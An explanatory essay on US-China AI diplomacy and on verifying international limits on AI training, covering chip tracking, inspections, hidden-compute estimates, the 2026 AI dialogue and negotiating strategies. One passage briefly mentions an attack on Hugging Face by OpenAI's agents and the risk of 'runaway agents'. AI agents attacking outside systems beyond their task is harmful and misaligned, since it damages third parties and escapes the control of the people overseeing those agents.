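Inspectors could also check a developer's own records. The developer would save copies of the model during training, and inspectors would rerun randomly chosen stretches of the training to see whether the results match. If 1% of the stretches were false, 300 random checks would have about a 95% chance of catching at least one (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). The developer would worry about losing secrets, so the checks would have to run on secure machines that both governments trusted. They also would not detect training on undeclared chips.

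*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, describes six mostly independent layers of verification, including security features inside chips, separate devices that monitor the chips, and protection for whistleblowers. The layers are meant to work together so that anyone cheating would have to defeat all of them. Baker and his colleagues expect that governments could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI this way, but warn that some of the technology doesn't exist yet or hasn't faced serious attempts to break it.

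| Method | What it can show | Main weakness | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite pictures and power data | Large data centres | Can't show what the chips do | In use |
| Sales and customs records | Who bought new chips | Smuggling and Chinese-made chips | In use but unreliable |
| Location checks | Roughly where a chip is | Owners may tamper with chips | Early commercial use |
| Visits by inspectors | How many chips a site has and how they connect | Governments may refuse, especially at military sites | Routine in nuclear arms control, untried for AI |
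| Limits and monitors on chip connections | Whether large-scale training is likely | Reinforcement learning resembles ordinary use | Research |
| Re-running samples of training | Whether a developer's records are true | Misses undeclared chips | Research |
| Special security features in chips | Whether a chip obeys set limits | Chips already in use lack most of them | Mostly research |
| Spies and whistleblowers | Secret projects | Depends on luck and brave people | In use |

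### What could a country hide?

By a rough calculation, a treaty banning training runs of more than 5 × 10²⁶ operations, roughly the size of the largest runs in 2025, would hold up well against small-scale cheating. An H100 chip can do about 1.3 × 10²² useful operations in a year of training, so a forbidden run would take about 40,000 chip-years (5 × 10²⁶ / 1.3 × 10²²). A country that hid 1,000 chips would need about 40 years, and one that hid 10,000 would need about four.

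But China could already have enough chips to hide a much larger project, even one at the frontier, if inspectors lost track of 5% of them. If all of the nearly 900,000 American chips that the Commerce Department approved had arrived, China could have used 5% of them to finish the forbidden run in less than 11 months. This assumes that every chip was as powerful as an H100, which many were not.

Better training methods would weaken the treaty over time. If the computation needed to train the same model halved every year, it would fall to an eighth after three years, and 10,000 hidden chips could then train the model in six months. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit or also restrict research into better methods. The draft treaty includes such restrictions, but checking them would be much harder than counting chips, because an efficient new method may be a few pages of mathematics.

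Military bases are the most obvious place to hide an AI project. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* advises governments not to put AI data centres in sensitive military facilities, because neither side would want foreign inspectors there. If both militaries come to depend on frontier AI, governments will find this advice hard to follow. A secret programme might then be discovered only through a defector, as much of the Soviet biological weapons programme was.

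These weaknesses matter more for a long ban on superintelligence than for a short slowdown. A country can't easily assemble 50,000 hidden chips, build a power supply and train a frontier model during a six-month agreement unless it began before signing.

### What the two governments have agreed

Officials from the two countries met in Geneva in May 2024 for their first government talks on AI. That November, President Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech news report. Neither side conceded much, since there was no sign that either wanted to give AI that power. The agreement did not provide for inspections.

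Talks resumed at a higher level in September 2026. Bessent and Chinese vice premier He Lifeng agreed to lead an AI dialogue as part of their trade negotiations and held its first session that month, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. The United States proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents affecting national security.

Trump didn't sound eager for limits. On 24 September, just before his summit with Xi, he wrote that he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. Hours later, Xi spoke beside him of keeping AI under human control.

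After the summit, both governments announced the dialogue and a communication channel for incidents. The two statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) are almost identical, except that the White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese called them the "AI Dialogue". China's foreign ministry did not adopt the American wording but said it respected it, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*.

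Bessent said future talks could cover AI agents that nobody can control and the risk of terrorists or criminals using AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons, according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*. These subjects are promising because neither government gains if such groups become more dangerous. The Chinese foreign ministry called the dialogue an "important pathway" for global governance but wants the United Nations to have the central role, whereas Trump rejects global regulation.

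Few details of the incident channel were public by mid-November. The governments hadn't said who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). It isn't clear, for example, whether the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents would have been serious enough to report to Beijing. A warning could stop one country from mistaking the other's runaway agents for a deliberate attack, but only if officials sent it quickly and admitted an embarrassing failure.

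Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should take part in any major military decision involving AI, which goes beyond the 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons. But no written statement from the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese account was vaguer. Xi told Trump that the countries should prevent security risks and "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to the state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

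TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has said how it would check compliance. Neither has said what human involvement means, and Centrum.cz asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation or would have to confirm each attack. An officer might also approve whatever a machine recommended because there was no time to think, and counting chips would not reveal how attacks were approved.

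On 20 November Trump said that AI might be "too super" and that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails". He gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). The remark was a change from the day before, when he gave a speech in Shenzhen against regulation.

Military contacts have grown too. US and Chinese defence officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss crisis communication, and in Shanghai later that month to discuss unsafe encounters at sea, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). These meetings weren't about AI, but officials who already speak regularly could more easily handle an AI accident.

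It wasn't clear in early December whether the second round of the AI dialogue, due by the end of November, had taken place. Trump and Xi expected to meet for a fourth time that year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### Chinese objections to pacing

When American AI executives called for a slower pace in September, the Chinese government described the calls as "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook", according to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*. China's foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that confrontation would only disrupt global governance of AI.

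Chinese commentators questioned the companies' motives as well. Qi reports that Li Yong, a trade researcher, told the *Global Times* that talk of runaway AI was an excuse for companies whose huge investments hadn't given them a decisive lead. Another researcher, Zhou Mi, said that Americans assume others "will do to them what they would do to others". State media chose these experts, so their comments are better evidence of the official line than of what Chinese scientists think about the risks.

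The complaint has some substance. To Beijing, Amodei's mix of slower development and tighter chip controls can look like an offer to slow down together while the United States keeps China behind. Under the payoff numbers above, a government that expected to stay behind would have to put the danger at 35%, rather than 20%, before it preferred mutual restraint to racing alone.

Poorer countries share some of this suspicion. Pakistan, a founding member of China's new AI organisation, warned the UN Security Council in September that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology". Any limit on releasing model weights would fall heavily on Chinese companies and their foreign users. China could reasonably ask for something in return, such as access to American models or some relief from chip controls. But looser chip controls would shrink the American lead, so Washington would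 want reliable checks first.

Beijing might still accept some limits. Governments often bargain in private over proposals they attack in public. Two weeks after its complaint about the Cold War, the foreign ministry praised the new dialogue.

### Three ways to approach Beijing

One American strategy is to build a bigger lead and then negotiate. Anthropic and Bessent both think a lead gives Washington more bargaining power, and the history of arms control offers some support. The United States began to deploy new nuclear missiles in Europe in 1983, and four years later the Soviet Union agreed to a treaty banning that whole class of missile on both sides and allowing inspections.

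The Baruch Plan is a discouraging precedent. In 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, it proposed international control of atomic energy. The Soviet Union refused, partly because the Americans would have kept their bombs until the controls were working. A country that is far behind may prefer to catch up before it accepts limits. A bid for a decisive lead could also provoke sabotage. And if China builds its own chip industry before talks begin, an agreement will be harder to verify.

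Negotiating now would take advantage of the fact that most of the world's AI chips still come from companies that the United States and its allies can influence. It would also give engineers time to test inspection methods before anyone has to rely on them. The main risk is that talks replace action, or that China uses them to win looser chip controls in exchange for promises nobody can check. In *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, Campbell (2026) considers a sweeping agreement to slow AI unlikely but sees an opening for cooperation on AI's most dangerous risks.

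Amodei proposed a similar sequence to the Security Council in September. Countries would first agree on something easy, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. They would then build a worldwide alert system and ways to check each other's promises. But a ban on AI-made biological weapons would not slow recursive self-improvement while countries developed ways to verify larger limits, which could take years.

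The United States could also slow down by itself while it talks with China. A country with a lead of several months can slow down briefly and stay ahead even if its rival doesn't join. John Strand, who owns an American security company, told TechRadar that slowing down works only if each side believes the other will do it too, which is true of a long halt. A short slowdown would show Beijing that the Americans take the danger seriously, and would answer the charge that they want only others to slow down.

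In June 1963 Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries didn't, and that August the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning such tests. But an earlier pause had ended in 1961, when the Soviet Union suddenly resumed testing after almost three years. The United States and the Soviet Union could detect nuclear explosions in the atmosphere from far away, so each knew quickly whether the other had stopped. Chinese officials can't yet see whether an American AI company has slowed down, and might suspect that it was still training in secret. An American slowdown would be easier for them to believe if the outside evaluators that Anthropic has promised to admit could publish what they found.

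The three strategies can overlap. While the dialogue continues, the United States could enforce its chip controls, pay for research on inspections and adopt a short waiting period for new models. A waiting period with a fixed end would also give China a limited time to respond. If China refused to discuss even a matching delay, Washington could let the period expire, having lost at most a few months.
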